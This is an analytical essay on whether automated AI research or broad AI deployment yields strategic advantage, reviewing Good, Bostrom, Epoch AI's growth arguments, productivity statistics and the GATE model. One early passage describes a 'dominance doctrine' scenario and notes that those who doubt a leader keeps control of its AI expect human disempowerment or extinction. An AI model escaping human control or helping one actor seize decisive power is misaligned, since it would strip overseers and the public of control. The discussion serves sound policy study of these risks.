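# Automated AI research or economy-wide deployment: which gives strategic advantage in AI, and to whom

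## What are the two views, and what counts as strategic advantage?

Economists, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and governments disagree about which of two uses of AI matters more for wealth and power. One is AI research automation, in which engineers use AI systems to design, test and improve other AI systems. The other is broad deployment, the spread of AI through ordinary work in offices, shops, hospitals and software firms, which accounts for most of what AI systems do now.

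Automated AI research and economy-wide deployment each create a feedback loop. In the research loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the deployment loop, AI in use earns income that pays for the next AI or generates data that improves it. The disagreement is largely about which loop is stronger and who stands to gain from it.

### The research view

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the research loop in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion".

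Good wrote mainly about humanity as a whole. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to competition between AI projects. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In his account, whether the leading project gains one depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before its nearest rival begins, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up by copying, spying or investing.

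*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects modern versions of this position under the name "dominance doctrine", without endorsing it. According to the doctrine, AI systems first become able to do most or all AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Shortages of chips or energy may then slow things down, but AI can help with those too, for instance by designing faster chips. From that point the pace depends on how good the best available AI is at research, so whoever has the best AI improves fastest and the gap widens. The leader then uses its AI for weapons, cyberattack and missile defence, until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Proponents also assume that the leader keeps control of its own AI. People who reject that assumption but accept the rest tend to expect human extinction or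 disempowerment instead.

A small lead could matter much more if automation speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both follow the same path. At today's pace, the leader's AI is better by three months of progress. If automation raises the pace tenfold, the same lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The follower will still reach the leader's present position three months later, so the leader's advantage lies in what it can do during those three months. The argument therefore depends heavily on how better AI is turned into usable power.

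Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a more guarded case and call the evidence for such an explosion preliminary. They worry about an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years. They also give reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. The work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. They write that automating this research would give a company "a major competitive edge". The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know the work from inside and whose employers have a stake in it.

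### What the developers say they want

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* traces OpenAI's plan to automate AI research to a livestream in October 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said then that an intern-level research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met the first goal on time. It defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the automated researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the automated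 researcher under the first of the company's three main goals, alongside work to keep AI aligned with human intentions. The second was scientific progress and economic growth.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, "given enough compute", meaning enough chips and data centers. The company added that it was not there yet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the phrase more loosely, to describe a research loop in which people still take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

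The distinction matters for policy. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

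These statements are good evidence of what the developers intend, but weaker evidence that the first to succeed will pull away from its competitors. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Yet in November 2026 Amodei described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The prediction may still come true, since the later cycles have yet to run, but by Amodei's account no such gap had opened by then.

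### The deployment view

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the opposing case as researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, because most labor goes into that work. They expect research to remain a minor source of that value, even after AI can do all of the research.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI argues against two different claims. The first is that AI will enrich the world chiefly through research and development (R&D) of every kind, including medicine and energy. The second is that automating *AI* research would by itself set off an explosion in AI progress. The research view depends only on the second. Someone could consistently think that laboratory science adds little to growth each year and that the first company to automate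 AI research will still outpace everyone else.

Erdil and Barnett think AI could raise economic growth to ten times its present rate or more. They expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over a widening range of tasks over several years or decades, mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure. They expect the full automation of research to come late, since a system able to do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs. The scale of change they expect sets them apart from many of the people whom Amadori and colleagues group under a "replacement doctrine", who generally expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order.

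### Two measures from economics

Much of the dispute depends on how output changes when one input, such as labor, researchers or chips, increases. Economists measure this in two ways.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. Epoch AI puts the labor elasticity of output in the United States at around 0.6, so one percent more labor yields about 0.6 percent more output, and ten percent more yields about six percent. Multiplying by 0.6 is less accurate for large changes. With a constant elasticity of 0.6, doubling labor raises output by about 52 percent, not 60, because 2 to the power 0.6 is about 1.52.

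The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Take a laboratory that needs researchers and experimental compute, which is computing used to test research ideas, as distinct from final training runs and from serving users. A standard formula for its output, with equal weight on each input, is

output = (½ · R^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here R is research labor, C is experimental compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and research labor then rises 100-fold (by running AI researchers, say) while compute stays fixed. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to √(RC), so output rises tenfold, and more researchers will always raise it further. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At 0.7, for example, output rises only about 3.7-fold, and no number of extra researchers can raise it beyond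 about fivefold.

The value of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI cites as a comparison. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research. This gap is serious because a research loop could run on existing chips if the value is slightly above 1, but must wait for new ones if it is slightly below.

### Who the actors are

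Four kinds of actor could gain from either loop.

| Actor | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains frontier models, the most capable of their time | Anthropic |
| Compute holder | Owns or supplies the chips and data centers on which developers train and run AI | CoreWeave, which rents out data centers equipped with AI chips |
| Deployer | Uses AI in its own production or services | JPMorgan Chase, a bank whose staff use AI tools in their work |
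| Distributor | Controls a channel through which users reach AI | Apple, which decides which AI services to build into the iPhone's software |

Some companies are several of these, and Google is all four. It trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, owns data centers, and reaches users through its search engine, the Android operating system and its office software. As a deployer, Google reports using AI in almost all of its code and configuration work, according to Chan and colleagues. A finding that "developers lose and distributors win" would therefore mean something different for Google than for Anthropic, which depends far more on other companies' chips and channels.

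States can fit more than one category in the table. A government can own data centers, deploy AI in its services or armed forces, or restrict what companies may sell abroad. The dominance doctrine is largely about states, while most of the commercial evidence is about firms.

### Value, income and power

"Winning" in AI can mean at least three things, though people often speak of it as a single thing. An actor can achieve one of them without the others.

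*Value created* is an activity's benefit to everyone it affects. *Income kept*, which economists call value capture, is the part of that value the actor keeps as income. *Power over others* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, or to stop them from doing what they want.

The World Wide Web shows how far creating value can diverge from earning income or gaining power. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and in 1993 CERN released the software for anyone to use without royalties. The Web created enormous value, but CERN kept almost none of it as income and gained no hold over the people who used the Web. Much of the income and some of the power went to companies that built on top of it. For example, a company whose search engine most people use can decide which businesses they find.

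The two views are largely about different items on this list. Erdil and Barnett make a claim about value created, with a corollary about income. They note that most of the gains from R&D go to people other than the firm that does it, which weakens the incentive to use AI for research. Proponents of the dominance doctrine make a claim about power. Both could be right, because a country might draw nearly all its new wealth from AI in ordinary work and still be at the mercy of a rival with better cyberweapons. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A developer might also automate research first and create great value, but keep little of it because competitors match its models within months and force prices down.

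Strategic advantage is best understood as a position in income or power that rivals cannot soon match. Creating value is not enough. Income qualifies when it buys something competitors cannot easily get, such as scarce chips, and it can become power when others come to depend on the seller. The advantage comes in degrees. The mildest form is a head start of a few months, and the most extreme is Bostrom's world domination. What the research organisation RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage" falls somewhere between them. It is a lead that economic feedback widens until rivals can no longer contest it.

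The developers do not publicly predict the extreme outcome or say they want it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours an industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a sole winner. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei believes that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute, but he regards that as very different from a future with only one or a few companies. The concentration he describes comes from hardware, which both loops need.

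## Why do Epoch's researchers expect most value to come from outside research?

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the view, which they say is common among the heads of AI companies, that AI will enrich the world mainly by speeding up research. Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which Erdil and Barnett classify as research (in biology, neuroscience and economics). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about curing all diseases and solving energy problems. Sam Altman compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he still expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass everything else.

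Critics have pointed out that these executives were describing how large AI's benefits could be, not dividing them between research and ordinary work. That is a fair complaint about the framing, but Epoch's researchers instead base their argument on what research has contributed to past growth, where most labor goes, who keeps the gains from research, and which jobs AI will take over first.

### How much growth has come from research?

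Economists often measure growth through *labor productivity*, which is output per hour worked. They split its growth into three parts. The first comes from workers having more or better equipment (capital deepening), and the second from workers becoming more skilled. The rest is growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Research raises TFP, but so do better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing methods from one firm to another.

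Erdil and Barnett use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which show that American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and TFP by about 0.8 percent. In the same data, privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year. For public research, they rely on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), a study of how productivity changed after major changes in federal research budgets. They interpret its results to mean that public research produced a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. All research together would then have added about 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labor productivity growth. Capital deepening supplied about half of labor productivity growth.

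The figure for private research covers only *spillovers*, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The paying firm's own return is counted in the statistics on capital. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives both for 1987 to 2024. Private research added 0.2 points a year through spillovers and another 0.1 through capital, while labor productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens credit government research with a fifth of TFP growth in the business sector since the Second World War. At a TFP growth rate of 0.9 percent, that is a little under 0.2 points a year. Including the return counted under capital and the contribution of government research, research added just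 under 0.5 points a year, or about a quarter of labor productivity growth.

A bigger uncertainty is that the Bureau estimates the 0.2 points using an assumed rate of return. It adds up past research spending, subtracts depreciation to get a stock of knowledge, and multiplies the growth of that stock by the assumed rate. The Bureau's 2018 note *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* puts the rate at 30 percent for private research and 10 percent for public research. In 2016, for example, the private stock grew by about $55 billion, and 30 percent of that is about $16 billion. This is roughly a tenth of one percent of the American economy, close to the 0.09 points in the Bureau's table. If the true return were 60 percent, private research would have contributed twice as much. The assumed rate for public research looks far too low, since Fieldhouse and Mertens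 find returns of 140 to 210 percent on government research outside defence.

Growth accounting also credits capital with growth that research made possible. Firms bought more computers over these decades partly because computers kept getting better and cheaper. In the standard Solow growth model, higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms install more of it and output per hour eventually rises by more than TFP did. With a labor elasticity of 0.6, one percent more TFP leads to about 1.7 percent more output per hour. The 0.4 points that Erdil and Barnett attribute to research would then explain about 0.7 points of growth, a little over a third of the total. Doubling the return on private research as well would bring the share to about half. These statistics alone therefore cannot establish that research was a minor source of growth, though it may well have been.

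Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that the 20 percent covers only formal research. AI could also speed up what he calls "generally figuring things out", which goes on in every workplace. He is probably right that much growth comes from this. But this supports the deployment view at least as much as the research view, because firms get these improvements by using AI in their ordinary work.

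### What would an extra worker add?

Past growth is a weak guide to where AI would be most useful next, so Erdil and Barnett compare elasticities. They think the elasticity of output with respect to labor, 0.6, is probably about five times that of R&D, which implies 0.12 for R&D. They also say the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Their rule of thumb is to automate whatever the economy currently pays the most for.

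Doubling all research would raise output by about 9 percent, while doubling ordinary labor would raise it by 52 percent, but doubling ordinary labor takes 20 times as many new workers. While AI workers are scarce, it makes more sense to compare the gains from adding the same number of them to each.

Suppose ordinary workers and researchers earn the same, so there are 20 ordinary workers for every researcher. An added worker's contribution is proportional to the elasticity for that kind of work divided by the number of people doing it. That gives 0.12 / 1 = 0.12 for research and 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 for ordinary work. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, an extra researcher therefore adds four times as much as an extra ordinary worker.

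Erdil and Barnett also consider a higher elasticity for research, about 0.3. This figure is implied by the estimates of Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that all growth in total factor productivity comes from research. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, but point out that even then research would have only half the elasticity of labor. At that elasticity, however, adding a researcher would raise output ten times as much as adding an ordinary worker.

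The advantage shrinks as the number of researchers grows. The table follows both cases, assuming that the elasticities stay constant.

| | R&D elasticity 0.12 | R&D elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output gain if AI workers equal to 1% of ordinary labor do ordinary work | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Output gain if the same number do research | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Growth of the research workforce before an extra ordinary worker adds as much as an extra researcher | 4-fold | 10-fold |
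| Best division of further AI workers, research to ordinary work | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 |

The best use of the first AI workers is therefore research, but most of a large AI workforce should do ordinary work. Barnett has answered critics by restating the thesis in terms of elasticities, arguing that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labor throughout the economy. On these figures, he is right about the total effects on output. But a company or government with a limited supply of AI workers could accept his claim and still assign them to research first.

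The supply of AI researchers may not stay limited for long. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The developer would soon have far more AI researchers than the thousands of people it employs now, and many of those AIs would be more useful doing ordinary work.

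The comparison has other weaknesses. The elasticity of 0.12 covers all R&D spending, including laboratories and equipment. If only half of the effect comes from researchers, the fourfold advantage falls to twofold and the tenfold advantage to fivefold. Constant elasticities also become unreliable for very large changes, in ordinary work as well as in research. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.7 and capital stays fixed, unlimited extra labor could raise output only about 8.5-fold. Erdil and Barnett expect the growing economy to keep investing in new capital, which would lift that limit but take time.

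Some critics doubt that figures for human researchers apply to AI. People take decades to train, can hold only a few things in mind at once and manage only several hours of hard mental work a day. AI without those limits might get far more out of research than past data suggest. But it might also get far more out of ordinary work, so this objection does not clearly favour either side.

### Who keeps the gains, and when do they arrive?

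Research usually takes a long time to pay off. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that productivity begins to rise significantly only about eight years after an increase in non-defence government research budgets, and stays higher until at least 15 years after the increase. The eventual effect is large. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* summarises Fieldhouse and Mertens' finding as a 0.2 percent rise in national productivity for every one percent increase in the federal stock of R&D. On that estimate, federal research alone has a higher elasticity than the 0.12 that Erdil and Barnett's figures imply for all research.

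A delay matters because investors value later gains less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a gain that begins eight years late is worth about 47 percent of one that begins now. How much of the gain a private firm can keep also matters. The Bureau's figures of 0.1 points through capital and 0.2 through spillovers suggest that the paying firm keeps about a third, although rounding makes this very approximate. The next table applies both corrections, assuming for simplicity that a firm keeps all its gains from ordinary work.

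| Value of an extra researcher relative to an extra ordinary worker | R&D elasticity 0.12 | R&D elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | 10 |
| Gains begin eight years late | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Firm keeps a third of the gains | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Under Erdil and Barnett's preferred elasticity, a private firm would gain more by using an extra AI worker for ordinary work, even though society would gain more from research. Under the higher elasticity, research is the better use for both the firm and society. A firm that demanded a return of 20 percent a year would discount the delayed gains from research more heavily. It would prefer ordinary work under either elasticity, by a wider margin than before under the preferred one and by a narrow margin under the higher one.

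Their essay is therefore more convincing about where companies will use AI than about where AI would do the most good. They suspect that, for the foreseeable future, AI developers will earn more from systems that browse the web, operate business software and do standard office tasks than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that help with biology and medicine.

They also offer a check based on what firms already spend. Capital deepening explains about half of productivity growth and private research about a tenth, so if both face equally steep diminishing returns, firms should invest about five times as much in capital as in research. American spending fits this ratio, at about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research. But the one-tenth figure for research comes from the Bureau's spillover estimate, which excludes the returns that firms receive. Firms invest for their own returns,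 so the match may be partly a coincidence.

Both corrections probably apply less to AI research than to research in general. The eight-year lag comes from government research, whereas a developer can use a better training method in its next model. The developer can also keep the method secret and benefit from it across every copy of the model it sells, at least until competitors find something similar.

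### Which jobs will AI automate first?

Most of a medical scientist's tasks require more than abstract reasoning, according to an analysis by Erdil and Barnett. They were testing the common expectation that AI will automate science before everything else because research looks like abstract reasoning, which AI has become good at. They took the job's 14 tasks from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and judged whether someone could do each one with language, logic and mathematics alone, which includes writing reports and code. Six could be done this way, among them writing journal articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks could. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

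They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations. They concluded that much of the work requires physical presence or the ability to run a complex project over a long period. An AI system that could do all of this could also do a wide range of routine jobs. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research.

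This is a good argument about the *full* automation of laboratory science, though some of the classifications are debatable. Erdil and Barnett classified "plan and direct studies" and investigating the causes of disease as tasks that require more than abstract reasoning. Both require judgement over long projects, but an AI system could do much of either without physical work. Their test also applies to whole jobs, while AI can speed up research by taking over only some of the tasks.

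Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to estimate how much. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI performs a share γ of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so slow tasks hold back the whole project. A laboratory with a fixed budget moves its money to wherever it helps most. If AI becomes so productive that its tasks cost almost nothing, his equations imply that research speeds up, compared with people doing everything, by a factor of

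(1 / (1 − γ))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

If AI does six of the medical scientist's 14 equally weighted tasks, γ is about 0.43. Research would then go 1.75 times as fast if tasks could not replace each other at all (σ = 0), about three times as fast if σ were 0.5, and about 6.5 times as fast if σ were 0.7, the value for manufacturing. These speeds are limits, which AI would approach only if it became extremely good and cheap at its six tasks, and new ideas might become harder to find as research advances. Still, science could speed up considerably while people did more than half of the tasks, even if full automation comes late, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

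The choice of a medical scientist matters even more for the research loop, because AI researchers do almost all of their work on computers. That is partly why Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research early. They add that AI agents can quickly test changes to an AI system, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world.

Other critics of the essay have given further reasons that together make AI research a plausible early target for automation. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the AI were expensive to run. Exceptional ability also seems to matter more in research than in many other jobs. Researchers can try many ideas and keep the best, so an unreliable system can still be useful if it is occasionally brilliant, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right. Few laws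 require that a person do the research. None of these arguments shows that AI can do the whole job.

O*NET is not well suited to settling the question. Epoch AI (2026) itself has since warned that the database's tasks are too coarse to track automation in AI research, even in the occupations closest to "AI researcher". Data on how people use AI provide better evidence.

### What do usage data show?

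Usage data from 2026 suggest that the main divide in AI use is between digital and physical work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of the use of Claude but only 4 percent of American employment. Transport, food preparation and construction are underrepresented. Heavy use in programming makes early automation of AI research more likely, because the two require many of the same skills. But most programming is not AI research, so this use also fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will do a lot of ordinary work first. When people use Claude's chat and office tools for work, they most often produce a document or report.

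The same report provides some support for the argument about salaries. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations use more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A typical conversation in the highest-paid third uses about twice as many as one in the lowest-paid third. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens.

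Scientists appear to use AI heavily. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* finds that writers, scientists and researchers use it five to 12 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. But they use it disproportionately for data analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions, published in November 2026. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of research sessions in Claude and 48.1 percent in Claude Code, its programming tool, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6 percent of their time on it. Scientists in the accompanying survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. This fits Erdil and Barnett's picture of science, in which AI helps most with the digital part and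 the other parts limit overall progress.

Anthropic's own offices allow a more direct comparison, since AI research and ordinary office work take place there side by side. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. The ratio was 19 to one in the company's research groups, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The newspaper also reports how much output per employee grew between December 2025 and May 2026:

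| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1-fold |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1-fold |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7-fold |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4-fold |

Within this company, AI went furthest in technical work but also changed office work during the same months. The numbers need some caution, because a count of code changes is a poor measure of their value and Anthropic sells the product whose benefits it is measuring. It is also far from typical, since few companies have as much reason or ability to automate their own research. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so human attention limits how much use the company can make of the agents.

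On balance, the evidence counts against the order of events Erdil and Barnett expect for AI research, at least for partial automation, but supports it for sciences that depend on laboratories. But early automation of AI research would not by itself refute their claim about economic value.

### What does this mean for power?

Erdil and Barnett expect most AI systems to earn their revenue from ordinary tasks, but they do not say which companies would keep that revenue. They also do not discuss military strength or whether one company or country could use AI to coerce others.

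Economic output is an imperfect measure even of value. One critic noted that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on output. Barnett replied to a similar objection that calling research less valuable does not mean calling technological progress less important, because progress also needs infrastructure, tools and much ordinary labor to run experiments and put the results to use. This distinction is sensible, and it means that broad automation could be the main route to new medicines as well as to higher output. It does not settle who would control the most important technologies.

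An activity's share of the economy is a poor guide to the power it provides. The United States spends roughly 3 percent of its output on defence, and Jones puts R&D at about the same share. Critics of the essay argue that a country could gain more power by automating research in a few fields, such as AI, chip design, cyberwarfare and weapons, than by automating ordinary labor and becoming richer. They expect competition between states to push governments toward automating this research. Erdil and Barnett can't refute this argument with their figures, which measure output. The critics don't estimate how much power such research would bring.

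Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of visible and disruptive automation before AI transforms growth or technology. They think this will profoundly shift public opinion, and warn policymakers not to assume that people will keep seeing AI as they do today. Their essay also implies that governments and rival companies would have time to respond before anyone gained an overwhelming lead. But that depends on AI automating ordinary work before AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

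## What does Epoch's growth model show about deployment?

Past growth cannot show what would happen if AI took over a third or half of all work, because nothing like that has happened before. In March 2025, Epoch AI released a simulation of the world economy that explores this question, called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations. Erdil and Barnett helped build the model, so it is more a detailed version of the deployment view than independent evidence for it.

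### How the loop works

In GATE, a single imaginary planner controls the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and investment, aiming to give a typical household the best consumption over the long run. The deployment loop then runs in five steps.

1. The planner buys chips and pays for research into better chips and better software. At the start, a dollar buys chips that perform about 10^18 operations a year. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, partly because new chip factories take about two years to build, and about 30 percent of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year.
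2. Chips and software together determine *effective compute*, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much the software gets out of each one. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only the chips built afterwards.
3. The planner spends part of the effective compute on training AI, and more training lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. The share starts at 10 percent. Under the default settings, it begins to rise once training passes about 10^30.5 operations, grows by about 15 percentage points with each further tenfold increase, and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5.
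4. The rest of the effective compute runs the trained AI. The paper measures this AI labor in "digital workers", meaning the number of people it would take to do the same work. Digital workers add to human labor and raise output.
5. The planner invests part of the extra output in more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, expected its treatment of hardware and software to become a benchmark for other economists. The link between training and task automation is much less certain. Nobody knows how much training it would take to automate every task, and the paper's default is a rough estimate based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can set this figure anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

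### How much can partial automation add?

GATE's results depend heavily on how the model combines tasks. The total labor input is

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65 by default.

Here Tᵢ is the labor, human and AI together, that goes into task i, and the integral adds up all tasks. A ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, so the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. Output is then

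Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35,

where K is capital and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant.

Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks and supplies unlimited labor for them. Because ρ is negative, a very large Tᵢ raised to the power ρ is almost zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum. If all L people move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets L / (1 − f). The labor input becomes

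T = L · (1 / (1 − f))^((1 − ρ) / (−ρ)) = L · (1 / (1 − f))^2.54.

If people whose tasks AI takes over stop working instead, the exponent is only 1.54. The paper's own example confirms this version of the formula, which gives the same 2.25-fold increase the paper reports for unlimited labor on a third of tasks with ρ at −0.5. The table shows the limits for the default ρ.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum rise in labor input if people move to other tasks | Maximum rise in labor input if they stop working | Maximum rise in output if people move and capital stays fixed |
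|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 6.4-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold | 45-fold |

These limits are relative to an economy in which people do every task. GATE starts with AI already doing 10 percent of tasks and with ample computing power for them. From that starting point, the labor input can rise at most about 1.9-fold by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 4.4-fold by the time it can do 50 percent.

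The formula has the same form as the one Jones uses for research, so automating half the tasks in a field helps about as much in accountancy as in AI research, provided that tasks are equally hard to substitute for one another in both fields.

How easily one task can replace another is very uncertain. Erdil and colleagues derive the default ρ from estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the American economy, which is a different question. They let users choose any ρ between −5 and −0.2. At 50 percent automation, that range allows the labor input to rise between 2.3-fold and 64-fold.

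The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a related objection in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). GATE uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus as easily as it can replace any other task. Benzell thinks most tasks are fairly easy to substitute, but expects a minority of indispensable ones to hold back the economy. He therefore advises users to choose a lower ρ than would fit the average task. That would reduce the gains from partial automation but not from full automation.

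### What did the simulations find?

Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that, under the model's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. "Explosive growth", which they define as more than 30 percent a year, requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, gives a broader range for growth, from two to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by less than 2 percent over a decade.

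Potlogea and Ho also switched on three optional frictions together:

- The planner underestimates the effect of AI research spending by a factor of ten. This imitates the way spillovers discourage companies from investing.
- The planner initially sees a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, which makes large investments riskier.
- People cannot move to other tasks when AI takes over their own.

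With all three, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Explosive growth still occurs, but only around full automation.

The default settings also produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "far too aggressive". Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that growth this fast would require large gains in mining, cleaning and other physical work within two years. Even with the most pessimistic amount of training the software allowed, he got 10 percent growth in 2030. He thinks a useful model should allow for a future without a takeoff.

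Epoch AI's documentation describes the model's outputs as forecasts that depend on the chosen assumptions. Epoch considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers, and warns that the software may fail to find the planner's best plan under some settings.

### Why is growth so fast?

The growth rate depends on how quickly AI takes over new tasks as well as on how many it can already do. When AI can do 30 percent of tasks, automating another 1 percent of all tasks raises the maximum output by about 2.4 percent if capital stays fixed, or 3.7 percent if capital grows in step with the labor input. For automation to produce 20 percent growth, AI would have to take over another 5 to 7 percent of all tasks every year. At 1 percent of tasks a year, automation would add only about 2 to 4 percentage points to growth.

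AI automates tasks quickly in GATE because the model's planner invests so much. Potlogea and Ho report an optimal investment in AI of $25 trillion in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. The paper puts spending by the major AI firms in 2024 at about $200 billion, less than a hundredth of the optimal investment. The planner spends so heavily because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do most of their work, bringing full automation forward by even a few years would be worth many trillions of dollars.

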